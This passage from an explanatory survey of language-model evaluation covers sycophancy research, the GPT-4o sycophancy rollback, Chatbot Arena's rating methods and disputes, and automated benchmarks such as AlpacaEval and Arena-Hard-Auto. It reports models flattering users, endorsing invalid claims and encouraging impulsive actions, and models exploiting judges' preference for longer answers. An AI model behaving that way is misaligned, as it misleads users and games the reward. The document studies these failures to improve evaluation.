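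They used this scale to compare answers in three sets of human preferences. The gap is the share of pairs in which people preferred the more agreeable answer minus the share in which they preferred the less agreeable one.

| Dataset | Gap, all pairs | Gap when the user's claim was an invalid moral or interpersonal one |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's helpfulness and harmlessness data | 10.6 points | 3.4 points |
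| Chatbot Arena | 8.6 points | 23.4 points |
| Community Alignment | 1.5 points | −2.3 points |

Overall, people modestly preferred responses that agreed with the user, and the preference was often strong when the user was right. But Arena voters clearly favored agreement with invalid moral claims, while Community Alignment's annotators slightly favored disagreement with them. A developer can't assume that a small average preference for agreement is harmless, or that a preference found in one dataset applies to another.

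Sycophancy can also arise before preference training. In *Don't Blame The Preferences*, Yang, Zehr and colleagues (2026) ran three sycophancy tests on SmolLM3, OLMo 3 and Tülu 3 after each stage of training. In all nine combinations of model and test, the model's score after supervised training was at least 92% of its score after preference training. Preference training raised the score in only four cases, by an average of 4.2 points. A high score in a finished model is therefore weak evidence that preference training made it sycophantic.

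All three models have 8 billion parameters or fewer, and their developers trained them with DPO or a related method. The results may not apply to reinforcement learning on users' own ratings, which contributed to the best-known case of sycophancy in a released model.

### The GPT-4o rollback

On April 24 and 25, 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o in ChatGPT. The updated model flattered users, validated their doubts, fueled their anger and encouraged impulsive actions. By Sunday, April 27, OpenAI had decided the behavior was unacceptable. It changed the system prompt that night and began rolling back to the previous version on Monday. The rollback took about 24 hours.

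OpenAI published two accounts of a sycophantic update to GPT‑4o. *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* says the company focused too much on short-term feedback. *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains that the update combined several changes that had each looked beneficial alone, including better use of user feedback, memory and fresher data. One change added a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believes the changes together weakened its primary reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

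Suppose, for example, that the primary signal lowers the reward for a flattering answer by 0.5 points and the user signal raises it by 1 point. If the primary signal has 80% of the weight and the user signal has 20%, flattery reduces the total reward by 0.2 points. Changing the weights to 60% and 40% makes flattery increase the reward by 0.1 points, so training now encourages it.

OpenAI had several chances to catch the problem before launch:

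| Check | What OpenAI found |
|---|---|
| Offline evaluations | Results generally looked good |
| A/B tests, which gave the new model to a small number of users | Those users seemed to like it |
| Hands-on testing by experts | Some thought the behavior "felt" slightly off, but nobody explicitly flagged sycophancy |
| Sycophancy evaluation | The launch process did not include one |

OpenAI went ahead because users had responded well, a decision it later described as "the wrong call". The A/B tests were a poor check on the new reward signal because they relied on similar feedback. They measured thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, side-by-side preferences and usage, so a model trained to win users' approval was likely to do well on them.

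Afterward, OpenAI said it was adding sycophancy tests to its launch process. It promised to treat behavioral problems, such as deception and unreliability, as reasons to block a launch even when A/B tests look good. It also planned to give hands-on testing more weight, let volunteers try some models before release, and announce even subtle updates.

Both accounts come from the company responsible, and neither gives figures. OpenAI called its explanation an early assessment and did not report a training run without the user signal, so the size of that signal's contribution is unknown.

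### Which remedies have evidence behind them?

Checking answers against a known truth has the most direct support. When Wen and colleagues rewarded correctness, correctness improved, and the share of wrong answers that raters accepted rose much less than under the three imperfect rewards. Evaluators can do the same kind of check by mixing questions with known answers into a human comparison, and they should report how often raters accept wrong answers from each model. With 200 wrong answers per model, the 95% margin of error on the difference is about 10 points, small enough to detect the increases of 18 to 24 points in the original study. These questions can't measure how often raters are fooled on topics where nobody knows the answer.

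The evidence for expert raters is mixed. Hosking and colleagues found errors that crowdworkers had missed, and recommend using trained, well-motivated annotators. But the raters who accepted so many wrong answers and programs had relevant experience, practice on the task and a financial incentive to be right. Expert testers at OpenAI sensed a problem that the metrics had not shown, but the company launched anyway. Expert review is more useful when the reviewers know the subject and have the authority to delay a release.

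More time and better sources should help, but none of these studies compared raters with and without them. Groups of people with no time limit established the correct QuALITY answers, which is indirect evidence that extra time helps. However, the programming raters used more than nine of their ten minutes and still missed many faults. Evaluators could test this by giving a random half of their raters more time and a search engine. If the policy's win rate is lower in that half, some of its apparent advantage came from faults the other raters missed.

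Direct tests for sycophancy can detect behavior that users enjoy, but one test is not enough. Yang and colleagues found that preference training made Tülu 3 less likely to abandon a correct answer when a user objected (from 50.9% to 45.1%), but more likely to side with a user's stated opinion (from 84.8% to 92.0%). A developer who ran only the first test would have concluded that sycophancy had declined.

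The tests should also include users who are right, because otherwise a model that contradicted everyone would get a perfect score. They should cover the personal information that a deployed assistant receives, too. Bhattacharjee and colleagues found that, across 14 models, putting a matching profile of the user just before the question raised inappropriate agreement by about seven points.

The remaining remedy is to measure what happens after the conversation. Yang and colleagues cite studies in which sycophantic models misled novices, encouraged dependence and increased overconfidence. A thumbs-up at the end of a chat would record none of these effects. OpenAI said it would weigh long-term user satisfaction heavily, but it has not reported in either account whether this works.

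Even long-term satisfaction depends on what users notice, and someone who never learns that a model's advice was wrong may stay satisfied. Evaluators could instead check whether a program still works a month later, or whether a student can solve the next problem alone. Because many other things affect these outcomes, evaluators would need to assign users to models at random.

### When preference is the goal

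One reply to these findings is that preference is sometimes the goal. If a user prefers the warmer of two birthday poems, an expert can't show that the choice was wrong. OpenAI acknowledged that no single default personality could suit all 500 million people who used ChatGPT each week. For tone, humor and style, the best evidence of which answer is better is the user's own choice.

The reply holds when users can see everything relevant to their choice and nobody else bears the consequences, but it fails when they rely on the model for something they can't judge themselves. Sharma and colleagues found that assistants gave more favorable feedback on a poem or an argument when the user said they liked it or had written it. That may please someone who wants encouragement, but it doesn't help someone decide whether to submit the poem to a magazine.

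Many answers involve both taste and fact. In a travel plan, the choice between a museum and a beach is a matter of taste, but whether the museum opens on Mondays is a matter of fact. Evaluators can ask users which plan they prefer, but should check the opening hours separately.

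## What do public voting arenas measure?

A voting arena is a website where the person who writes a prompt also judges the answers. The best-known one, Chatbot Arena, opened in April 2023 as a university research project and is now called Arena. A visitor types any prompt and gets answers from two models, shown side by side as Model A and Model B. The visitor can continue the conversation, then votes for A, B, a tie or "both are bad". The site chooses the two models and reveals their names only after the vote. *AI Isn't Getting Dumber, We're Getting Pickier* (2026) points out that visitors therefore can't judge a model by its reputation.

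### From votes to ratings

*Chatbot Arena* (Chiang, Zheng and colleagues, 2024) describes fitting a Bradley-Terry model to all the votes. The fit gives each language model one rating, just as a reward model gives each answer one score. If the site ranked models by average win rate instead, a model could rise by meeting weak opponents. The site shows some pairs of models more often than others, so the fit gives less weight to each vote on a common pair.

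The leaderboard presents ratings on the Elo scale, which comes from chess. A lead of 400 points means odds of ten to one:

expected win rate = 1 / (1 + 10^(−gap/400))

The last column of this table uses the formula for 80% power from laboratory comparisons.

| Rating gap | Expected win rate | Decided head-to-head votes needed to detect the gap |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 50.7% | 38,000 |
| 10 | 51.4% | 9,500 |
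| 20 | 52.9% | 2,400 |
| 50 | 57.1% | 380 |
| 100 | 64.0% | 97 |
| 200 | 76.0% | 27 |

Suppose model A is rated 100 points above B, and B is rated 100 points above C. The Bradley-Terry model then predicts that A will beat C 76% of the time, even if nobody has compared them. The prediction can fail when models have different strengths. Chiang and colleagues used GPT-4-Turbo as the judge and found that GPT-4 beat Llama-2-70b-chat on 97% of prompts about programming games in Python but on only 53% of prompts about movies. Those win rates correspond to gaps of almost 600 and about 20 points. The overall gap between two models therefore depends on what visitors ask.

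Each rating has a 95% confidence interval. If a model faces evenly matched opponents with known ratings and there are no ties, the interval extends about 680/√n points on each side after n votes. That is 22 points for 1,000 votes and 7 points for 10,000. A model's rank is one plus the number of models whose entire interval lies above its own. If three models have ratings of 1500, 1490 and 1470, each ±8, the top two share first place and the other is third.

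### What an arena adds and gives up

Visitors keep supplying new prompts, so developers can't train on the whole test in advance. An arena also has far more raters than a laboratory study. By January 2024, Chatbot Arena had about 240,000 votes from 90,000 people, while InstructGPT relied on about 40 contractors. Visitors cast fewer than three votes each on average, so one person's taste has little influence on the result. They also judge answers to their own questions, so they don't have to guess what someone else wanted.

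Researchers who run public voting arenas know little about who is voting. Chiang and colleagues expected most users to be hobbyists and researchers eager to try new models, and warned that the prompts may not resemble professional use. An arena also can't give every model the same prompts, and nobody checks whether the winning answer is correct.

Chiang and colleagues tested how much the lack of checking matters by asking graduate students to judge a sample of battles without seeing the models' names. The students checked facts with a search engine and spent three to five minutes on each battle. They agreed with one another 79% to 90% of the time, and with the original voters 73% to 83% of the time. The researchers attribute most of the difference to voters making mistakes or overlooking factual errors.

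These mistakes made the gap between a strong model and a weak one look smaller. GPT-4-Turbo won 81% of visitors' votes against Llama-2-13b, but two of the students judged it the winner 87% and 89% of the time. On the Elo scale, the visitors' votes imply a gap of about 250 points and the students' judgments a gap of 330 to 370. Both groups still preferred GPT-4-Turbo, but when voters share a taste for a certain style, it can change which model ranks higher.

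### Style control

In August 2024, LMSYS's *Does style matter?* (2024), a post by the group that then ran the site, asked why GPT-4o-mini ranked so high and Claude so low. The group's answer was to add style to the Bradley-Terry fit:

log-odds that A wins = rating of A − rating of B + γ × (style of A − style of B)

Here the ratings are in natural-log units, and γ measures how much a feature such as length helps an answer win. The fit estimates γ and the ratings together. It can separate them because a model's answers vary in style from one battle to the next.

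Suppose model X beats model Y in 60% of all votes, a lead of 70 points, but usually writes longer answers. If X wins only 52% of the votes when the two answers are equally long, its lead at equal length is about 14 points, and length accounts for the other 56. When LMSYS controlled for length and markdown formatting, such as headings and lists, GPT-4o-mini fell in the ranking and Claude models rose.

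Like the length correction for reward models, style control can remove some real quality along with the bias. Arena gives a similar warning about a later version that controls for sentiment, because positive answers may also be better. The effects of style also depend on the task. Arena found different effects for answers based on web searches, and then made the ranking without style control the default on its search leaderboard. Developers should look at both rankings, because if a model does well only without style control, much of its lead probably comes from presentation.

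### The Llama 4 submission

In April 2025, the arena's rating for Meta's new Llama 4 Maverick came from a version called "Llama-4-Maverick-03-26-Experimental". In a statement quoted by the software developer and blogger Willison (2025), the site said this model was customized to optimize for human preference and that Meta should have made that clearer. The site released more than 2,000 of its battles for public review and said it would add the version of Maverick that people could download.

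Votes for the experimental version suggested, if anything, that training for human preference could win votes, but they didn't show how well people would like the model Meta had released.

### Publishing the best of several variants

Later that month, Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025) reported in *The Leaderboard Illusion* that Meta had privately tested 27 variants on the arena before releasing Llama 4. Google had tested ten between January and March. The audit covered two million battles and 243 models. Many of the researchers worked at Cohere, whose own models compete on the leaderboard.

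Publishing only the highest score raises the expected published score even if all the variants are equally good. Suppose that two variants both have a true rating of 1200, but chance gives each a score of either 1190 or 1210, equally likely. The higher score is 1210 unless both variants score 1190, which happens a quarter of the time, so the expected published score is 1205. Testing more variants raises it further, because each gives the developer another chance of a lucky score.

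The next table shows the expected excess for normally distributed errors. It uses the simple formula for the interval above, which gives a standard error of 11 points after 1,000 votes and 6.3 after 3,000.

| Equally good variants tested | Excess with 1,000 votes each | Excess with 3,000 votes each |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | 6 | 4 |
| 10 | 17 | 10 |
| 27 | 22 | 13 |
| 50 | 25 | 14 |

Singh and colleagues' own simulations gave much larger gains, but their paper reports inconsistent figures, with about 100 points for 10 variants in one passage and about 50 points for 20 in another. A 100-point gain from 10 variants would require their scores to have a standard deviation of about 65 points, several times what chance alone would produce after 1,000 votes. Arena replied that the researchers had chosen the spread arbitrarily. It estimated a gain of about 11 points after 50 tests and 3,000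 votes, close to the figure in the table, and added that the gain disappears as new votes arrive. If 3,000 votes overstate a rating by 11 points, 9,000 new votes reduce the excess in the combined rating to about 3.

The researchers also submitted two identical copies of Aya-Vision-8B, a Cohere model, under different names. One scored 1052 and the other 1069, with four other models between them. Arena pointed out that the uncertainty intervals overlap, and a 17-point gap is unremarkable when each score is uncertain by about 20 points. But this chance variation also supports Singh and colleagues' argument, because a developer who could publish only the higher score would benefit from luck.

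In practice, variants usually differ in quality, so part of the gain from choosing among them is genuine. The gain can be calculated as it is for a noisy proxy reward. If the variants' true ratings have a standard deviation of 15 points and chance adds errors of 11, the top scorer of ten will be about 29 points above average. About 19 of those points are real and 10 are luck. Arena argues that a good benchmark should help developers find their best model. But the 19 points measure only how much Arena's voters prefer the variant, and a developer who enters one model doesn't get them.

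### Unequal access to data

Developers whose models appear more often also see more prompts and votes. Singh and colleagues estimated that OpenAI received 20.4% of the arena's data and Google 19.2%, while 83 open-weight models together received 29.7%. A Google or OpenAI model could appear in up to 34% of a day's battles, compared with at most 3.3% for a model from Reka, a smaller company.

Arena objected that open models accounted for 40.9% of the leaderboard's battles, not the 8.8% it attributed to Singh and colleagues. Most of this disagreement is about definitions, since Singh and colleagues' figure of 8.9% covered only fully open-source models, and adding their figure for open-weight models brings the total to 38.6%. Arena also said it shows the best models more often, whoever makes them, to improve users' experience.

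It is less certain whether the extra data improves a model's rating. When Singh and colleagues raised the share of arena data in a fine-tuning mix from zero to 70%, the model's win rate on ArenaHard, an automated benchmark made from arena prompts, rose from 23.5% to 49.9%. Arena replied that the benchmark has only 500 prompts and uses an LLM judge, so this doesn't establish a gain in live voting. The result does show that training on arena prompts can help a model with similar ones, though the same training brought limited benefits on other tasks.

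### Two votes

*Dropping Just a Handful of Preferences* (2025) found that removing two votes, 0.003% of those in a set of arena data, moved GPT-4-0125-preview into first place ahead of GPT-4-1106-preview. In both votes, GPT-4-0125-preview had lost to a much weaker model, once on a request about Python packages and once on a request for C++ project ideas.

Upsets have a large effect because each vote changes a rating in proportion to the difference between the result and the predicted probability. A loss by a model with a 95% chance of winning lowers its rating almost twice as much as a loss in an even match. But removing two such losses from a model with 5,000 votes would usually raise its rating by less than a point. The two versions of GPT-4 must already have had nearly equal ratings, and calling them tied would have been more accurate than naming a winner.

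The finding also shows that routine decisions about data can determine which model ranks first. According to Arena's *Leaderboard Changelog*, the site limits the number of votes on very common prompts, which removes about 10% of votes, and discards conversations in which users try to identify a model. Since September 2025, it has also removed votes from people with statistically unusual voting patterns. Chiang and colleagues tested an early version of such a filter, which caught 13 of 25 users who had entered repetitive or meaningless prompts and wrongly flagged one of 25 ordinary users.

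### Arena's rules in 2026

The research project is now a company called Arena. In January, when it was still called LMArena, it announced $150 million in new funding and more than 5 million monthly users (LMArena, 2026). It sells evaluations to developers whose models it also ranks, including OpenAI, Google and xAI. By June, *Arena, the AI leaderboard everyone uses* (Constantin, 2026) put its annualized revenue from this service at $100 million. This gives outsiders more reason to want to check the rankings, though it is not evidence that payments affect them. Arena publishes its ranking code and a fraction of its data.

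Arena's *Live and Community-Driven LLM Evaluation*, last updated on April 30, 2026, sets out the current rules. They meet some of Singh and colleagues' demands:

| Singh and colleagues' recommendation | Arena's rule |
|---|---|
| Publish the scores of all private variants | Arena shares the results privately, and a developer may withdraw a variant |
| Limit private variants, for example to three at a time | Developers may test several, as far as Arena's system allows |
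| List every retired model | Arena keeps a public list |
| Choose pairs so as to reduce uncertainty fastest | Public models usually have equal chances, but new and leading ones may appear more often |

A model needs at least 1,000 votes to be listed. If people voted on it anonymously before its release, its score stays "preliminary" until enough new votes arrive. This reduces the benefit of a lucky score, but the developer still chooses which variant to release. The rules for early releases have been stricter since the Llama 4 dispute. The developer must confirm in writing that the version on Arena is identical to the one it will release, and Arena removes the model from the leaderboard if the two versions differ.

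What the ratings measure also changed in May 2026, when Arena began counting votes from ordinary chats that it had turned into battles partway through. These votes involve longer, harder prompts and more coding. Voters in these chats favored the answer on the left, and models from the same company as the one that wrote the earlier replies had an advantage. Arena corrects for both biases the same way it corrects for style.

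By October 2026, Arena also had separate leaderboards for code, documents, images, video and agents, which are models that carry out tasks using tools. The agent leaderboard is based partly on what users do, such as downloading a file or asking for another attempt. An index added on October 8 tracks failures such as unauthorized actions and false claims to have finished a task.

### Comparing two training runs

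An arena can compare two training runs if both models are on it at the same time, with the same system prompt and sampling settings. To measure the effect of preference training, developers need to enter both the policy and the supervised reference model. Arena's rules allow them to test both anonymously.

The difference between the runs must also be large enough to detect. Public arenas mostly match the two checkpoints against other models rather than each other, so comparing their ratings takes about four times as many votes in total as comparing them directly. By that estimate, detecting a 20-point gap would take nearly 10,000 votes. When Frick and colleagues used arena votes to compare policies trained with different reward models, each policy had an average of 2,032 battles, according to LMArena. That was enough to distinguish the best policy from the worst, but not policies with similar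 ratings.

Arena's AutoEval gives a faster estimate by replacing voters with a reward model trained on millions of past votes. For models released after its training data ended, its ranking correlated with the live one at above 0.98. Arena reports that AutoEval identified the better of two models more than 90% of the time when they were more than 10 points apart. Even live voting can't distinguish models within 5 points of each other. Developers can use AutoEval to shortlist checkpoints, but repeatedly selecting for its score is another way to optimize against a reward model, with the same risk of exploiting its errors.

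An arena can't reliably compare runs tested months apart if the mix of prompts has changed. It also isn't a good test of changes that voters are unlikely to notice, such as fewer false citations.

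## How do MT-Bench, AlpacaEval and their successors score a model?

An arena needs thousands of votes to rate a model, but an automated benchmark can score a checkpoint in minutes. Developers run the model on a fixed set of prompts, have an LLM judge or a program grade the answers, and combine the grades into one score. On many benchmarks, the score also depends on a second model, whose answers serve as the baseline.

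### MT-Bench

*Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena* (2023) introduced MT-Bench, a set of 80 questions that the researchers wrote by hand. It has ten questions in each of eight categories: writing, roleplay, extraction, reasoning, math, coding, science and technology, and the humanities and social sciences. Every question has two turns. In one, the model must write a travel blog post about Hawaii in the first turn, then rewrite it in the second so that every sentence starts with the letter A.

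In the usual version of MT-Bench, GPT-4 grades each answer from 1 to 10, and the model's score is the average of its 160 grades. The judge needs to see the whole conversation when grading the second turn, because it otherwise has trouble finding the earlier answer that the user refers to. For math questions, the judge first solves the problem without seeing the model's answer, and is then given that solution as a reference for grading.

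The judge can also compare two models directly. It sees each pair of answers twice, once in each order, and a model wins only if the judge prefers its answer both times. Any other result is a tie. Comparing every pair of models requires many more calls to the judge as models are added, since 20 models form 190 pairs.

In 2023, GPT-3.5 scored 7.94 out of 10 on MT-Bench and GPT-4 scored 8.99, which left about one point for later improvement. Small differences between top scores are also hard to trust. If a model's average grade per question has a standard deviation of 2 across the 80 questions, its score has a standard error of 2/√80, or 0.22, and a 95% interval of about ±0.44.

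A model can also score well after a small amount of training. The researchers fine-tuned one 7-billion-parameter model on about 3,000 selected conversations and another on a set with almost 80 times as many tokens. The two scored 5.95 and 6.00 on MT-Bench, but 37.3 and 47.1 on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of knowledge. The researchers concluded that a model can learn a style that GPT-4 rates highly from a few good conversations without gaining much knowledge, and recommended using both kinds of test.

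### AlpacaEval

AlpacaEval has 805 single-turn instructions from five existing datasets, including Anthropic's helpfulness and harmlessness data. For each instruction, the judge compares the model's answer with a stored baseline answer, and the two are shown in random order. The win rate is the average of the judge's preferences.

| | Version 1 | Version 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Baseline | text-davinci-003, an early OpenAI model | GPT-4 Turbo |
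| Judge | GPT-4 | GPT-4 Turbo |
| Each comparison counts as | A win or a loss, or half if the answers are identical | The probability that the judge prefers the model's answer |
| GPT-4's win rate | 95.3% | 23.6% |

The new baseline made the test harder. GPT-4 won nearly all its comparisons in version 1 but lost most in version 2.

Version 2 also records how sure the judge is. The judge names the better answer with a single token, and the software reads the probability it gave to each option. If the probabilities for the evaluated model's answers are 0.6, 0.6 and 0.1 on three instructions, the win rate is their average, 43%, whereas counting whole wins would give 67%. AlpacaEval's developers say an evaluation costs less than $10 and takes less than three minutes. They advise against using the benchmark to decide whether to release a model, because its instructions are fairly simple, its judges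 may favor style over accuracy, and it doesn't measure harm.

### Length-controlled win rates

LLM judges tend to prefer longer answers, so a developer can raise a raw win rate by making a model wordier. Dubois, Galambosi and colleagues (2024), in *Length-Controlled AlpacaEval*, estimate what the win rate would have been if the model's answers had been as long as the baseline's. They fit a logistic regression to the judge's preferences:

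P(model preferred) = 1 / (1 + e^−z)

z = (θ_m − θ_b) + φ · tanh(length difference / its standard deviation) + (ψ_m − ψ_b) · γ_x

The three parts of z are:

- **Model:** θ_m − θ_b is the overall difference in quality between the model m and the baseline b.
- **Length:** φ measures how much the judge's preference depends on the difference in length between the two answers. The tanh function levels off, so each additional paragraph matters less than the one before. If φ is 0.66, an answer one standard deviation longer than the baseline's adds 0.50 to z, and one that is two standard deviations longer adds 0.64.
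- **Instruction:** γ_x is the difficulty of instruction x for the baseline, and ψ_m − ψ_b measures how strongly that difficulty affects this comparison.

The calculation has three steps:

1. Fit all the models on the leaderboard together to estimate the difficulty of each instruction.
2. Keep those difficulties fixed and fit the other terms for each model separately. Adding a new model therefore doesn't change the scores of older ones.
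3. Set the length term to zero, calculate the probability of a win on each instruction, and average the 805 results.

Suppose z is 0.8 for one instruction, and length accounts for 0.5 of it. The predicted chance of a win is 69%. Removing the length term lowers z to 0.3 and the chance to 57%. The same correction has less effect when one model is strongly favored. If z were 3, removing 0.5 would lower the chance only from 95% to 92%.

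The correction applies only to the overall score. *Pinned and Still Unstable* (2026) points out that the correction doesn't change individual verdicts, so developers who read the judge's choices one by one will still see its preference for longer answers.

Dubois and colleagues tested the method by telling models either to be concise or to give as much detail as possible. These are some of the win rates, in percent, before → after length control:

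| Model | Told to be concise | Normal prompt | Told to give detail |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 Turbo | 22.9 → 41.9 | 50.0 → 50.0 | 64.3 → 51.6 |
| GPT-4 (June 2023) | 9.4 → 21.6 | 15.8 → 30.2 | 23.2 → 33.8 |
| Claude 2.1 | 9.2 → 18.2 | 15.7 → 25.3 | 24.4 → 30.3 |

With length control, asking GPT-4 Turbo for detailed answers raised its score by less than two points instead of 14. Claude 2.1's score still rose by five. Part of that gain may be deserved, since a detailed answer can contain useful information that a normal one leaves out.

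The correction also changed the ranking. The June 2023 version of GPT-4, which wrote short answers, rose 20 places. The largest falls were among open models trained with RLHF, which is consistent with their having learned to exploit the judge's bias toward longer answers. Across 38 models, the rank correlation with Chatbot Arena rose from 0.94 to 0.98, an encouraging but not conclusive improvement (p = 0.07).

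Developers could also try to exploit the correction by cutting most of a model's answers to a few characters and leaving intact only those that beat the baseline at a similar length. The regression would attribute the losses to length and predict a high win rate for answers of equal length. When Dubois and colleagues did this to GPT-4's answers, the raw win rate was 3.7% and the length-controlled win rate was 25.9%. They then added a penalty on large values of φ, which reduced the length-controlled rate to 12.2%.

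### When a longer answer is better

Length control uses a single φ for all of a model's answers, although some questions call for more detail than others. Bu, Huo and colleagues raise this objection to methods that remove length bias from reward models in *Beyond Excess and Deficiency* (2025). They say users typically want a longer answer when they ask "Explain to me like I'm five", while a direct answer is enough for a question about what makes garlic spicy.

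One study trained reward models on human comparisons of answers and divided the test pairs into "length-sensitive" and "length-neutral" ones. Two existing methods of correcting for length lowered the error rate on length-neutral pairs from 64% to 37–39%, but raised it on length-sensitive pairs from 19% to about 45%. Overall accuracy fell from 62% to 58–59%. A reward model that learned from the prompt how much length should count reached 63%.

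The objection is reasonable, but this experiment doesn't show how much it matters for AlpacaEval. Bu and colleagues divided the pairs by the lengths of the preferred and rejected answers, not by asking people how much detail each question needed. A reward model that favors long answers will do well on pairs in which the longer answer won. They also tested reward models, not benchmark scores.

Correcting for length can make a score harder to interpret. *The Delta Learning Hypothesis* (2025) trained one model on preferences labeled by GPT-4o and another on pairs of answers from two models, with the larger model's answer assumed to be better. The model trained on GPT-4o's labels wrote answers to AlpacaEval's instructions that were about 200 characters longer than the other's, and its length-controlled score was unexpectedly low. The paper gives the length correction as the likely reason. The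 score alone can't show whether users would have valued the extra text.

Developers should therefore report the raw win rate, the length-controlled win rate and the average answer length. If the same model wins on both rates, length probably doesn't explain the result. For example, in *Pinned and Still Unstable*, three judges preferred Qwen3-Next-80B to the larger Qwen3-235B. The smaller model wrote longer answers, but it still won after length control. If the two rates have different winners, people need to read the answers.

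### Arena-Hard-Auto

A benchmark for comparing checkpoints needs to detect small differences, and easy prompts often miss them. Li, Chiang and colleagues (2024), in *From Crowdsourced Data to High-Quality Benchmarks*, built Arena-Hard-Auto from 200,000 Chatbot Arena prompts. They removed duplicates, multi-turn conversations and non-English prompts, then sorted the rest into about 4,000 topics. GPT-4 Turbo checked each prompt for seven qualities, such as being specific, requiring expert knowledge or involving several steps, and gave it one point for each quality it had. The researchers discarded prompts with fewer than six points and topics with a low average, then drew two prompts from each of 250 topics.

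For each of the 500 prompts, the judge writes its own answer, then compares the model's answer with one from the March 2023 version of GPT-4. It chooses one of five verdicts, from a strong preference for one answer to a strong preference for the other, and repeats the comparison with the order swapped. A Bradley-Terry model turns the 1,000 verdicts into a win rate against the GPT-4 baseline. Resampling the verdicts gives a confidence interval.

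Li and colleagues compared three benchmarks on 20 leading models:

| | Arena-Hard-Auto | AlpacaEval 2, length-controlled | MT-Bench |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pairs of models whose confidence intervals don't overlap | 87.4% | 83.2% | 22.6% |
| Rank correlation with Chatbot Arena | 0.93 | 0.92 | 0.90 |
| Rank correlation with Chatbot Arena on hard prompts, with style control | 0.95, or 0.99 with style control | 0.88 | 0.91 |

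MT-Bench ordered the models about as well as the other benchmarks did, but it separated only about 43 of the 190 pairs of models with confidence. A benchmark with a high rank correlation may therefore still be unable to distinguish two similar checkpoints.

Correlations also depend on which models researchers include. AlpacaEval's correlation was 0.98 for the 38 models in Dubois and colleagues' study but 0.92 for these 20. Models are easier to rank when the group includes weak ones, which probably explains part of the difference. The correlation could be much lower than either figure for checkpoints from one training run.

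Arena-Hard-Auto can adjust its scores for length, headings, bold text and lists, using the same kind of style control as Chatbot Arena. Telling Llama 3.1 70B to give more detail raised its score from 44.5 to 53.5 without style control, but lowered it from 41.7 to 39.8 with style control.

Version 2, released in April 2025, has 500 new hard prompts and 250 creative-writing prompts. It also changed the judge to GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5, and the baseline to OpenAI's o3-mini for hard prompts and Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash for creative writing. Scores from the two versions are not comparable.

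### Checklists and rubrics

A judge that only has to choose the better answer may overlook what the user needed. To prevent this, WildBench (Lin, Deng and colleagues, 2024) gives the judge a checklist for each of its 1,024 tasks, which come from real chatbot conversations. The judge can grade an answer from 1 to 10 or compare it with answers from three baseline models of different strength. In comparisons, a clear win counts as 1, a slight win as ½ and a tie as 0, with negative values for losses.

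WildBench adjusts for length with a simple rule instead of a regression. If the judge slightly prefers an answer that is longer by more than a set number of characters, the result becomes a tie. With a threshold of 500 characters, an answer that wins slightly but is 600 characters longer gets no points. A clear win still counts in full, however long the answer is.

OpenAI's HealthBench, released in May 2025, goes further by giving every conversation its own scoring rubric. It contains 5,000 health conversations, and 262 physicians helped to write the criteria. Each criterion is worth between −10 and 10 points. A judge, GPT-4.1, decides whether the answer meets each one, and the score for a conversation is

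points earned / total of all positive points

Suppose a rubric gives 10 points for telling the user to call an ambulance, 6 for asking when the symptoms began and 4 for using plain language, and deducts 8 for recommending an unsafe dose. An answer that tells the user in plain language to call an ambulance but also recommends an unsafe dose earns 10 + 4 − 8 = 6 of the 20 possible points, or 30%.

Developers learn more from a rubric score than from a lost comparison, because they can see which criterion the answer failed. Rubric scoring also needs no baseline model, so its scores don't lose meaning as newer models outperform the baseline. But writing the rubrics takes expert time, and a rubric can fail to credit a good answer that its writers did not anticipate.

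### Instructions that code can check

For some instructions, a program can replace the judge. Google researchers released IFEval in 2023 with about 500 prompts and 25 kinds of checkable instruction, such as writing more than 400 words or using a keyword at least three times. Evaluators can report the share of instructions that a model follows or the share of prompts on which it follows all of them. If a model follows the only instruction in one prompt and two of the three in another, it scores 75% by instruction and 50% by prompt.

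IFEval also has strict and loose scores. The loose score allows small problems, such as an introductory line before an otherwise correct answer. Developers should state which score they used, since the same model can get different results on the two.

Developers can generate training prompts with the same 25 kinds of instruction that IFEval uses, so a high score may reflect practice on those instructions instead of a general ability to follow directions. Pyatkin, Malik and colleagues at the Allen Institute for AI (Ai2) created IFBench in 2025 to test this. It has 58 new kinds of instruction, and several leading models that did well on IFEval scored below 50% on it. IFBench will have the same weakness once developers train on its instructions.

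Neither benchmark measures the quality of an answer. For example, a nonsensical 401-word essay passes a test that requires more than 400 words. Preference training can therefore improve people's opinion of a model while its IFEval score falls, or the reverse, so developers need to look at both.

### How much room is left?

The older benchmarks have little room left to distinguish strong models. Stanford AIMS Lab's *Arena-Hard-Auto* page presents data for 72 models on the benchmark's first version, and the best average verdict is 0.79 on a scale from 0 to 1, for OpenAI's o1-mini of September 2024. The Qwen team's April 2025 announcement of Qwen3 used a different measure, win rate, and listed 95.6% for its largest model and 96.4% for Gemini 2.5 Pro.

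Saturation makes a benchmark less sensitive long before any model reaches a 100% win rate. Under the Bradley-Terry model, the number of prompts needed to detect a given improvement is proportional to 1/(p(1 − p)), where p is the win rate against the baseline. Detecting the same improvement therefore takes about five times as many prompts at a 95% win rate as at 50%.

| Benchmark | Judge or check | Baseline | Room at the top |
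|---|---|---|---|
| MT-Bench | GPT-4 | None | GPT-4 had 8.99 out of 10 in 2023 |
| AlpacaEval 2 | GPT-4 Turbo, from November 2023 | GPT-4 Turbo | Shrinking, because much newer models face a 2023 baseline |
| Arena-Hard-Auto, version 1 | GPT-4 Turbo | GPT-4, from March 2023 | Win rates above 95% by April 2025 |
| Arena-Hard-Auto, version 2 | GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 | o3-mini and Gemini 2.0 Flash | More than version 1 at release |
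| HealthBench | GPT-4.1, using rubrics | None | OpenAI's o3 scored 60% at release |
| IFEval | Program | None | Strong open models were near 90% in 2025 |
| IFBench | Program | None | Several leading models scored below 50% at release |

An old judge may not be able to tell which of two difficult answers is correct if the model under test is much better than the judge at mathematics or programming. The better-presented answer may then win. Replacing the judge can help, but it makes new scores incomparable with earlier ones.

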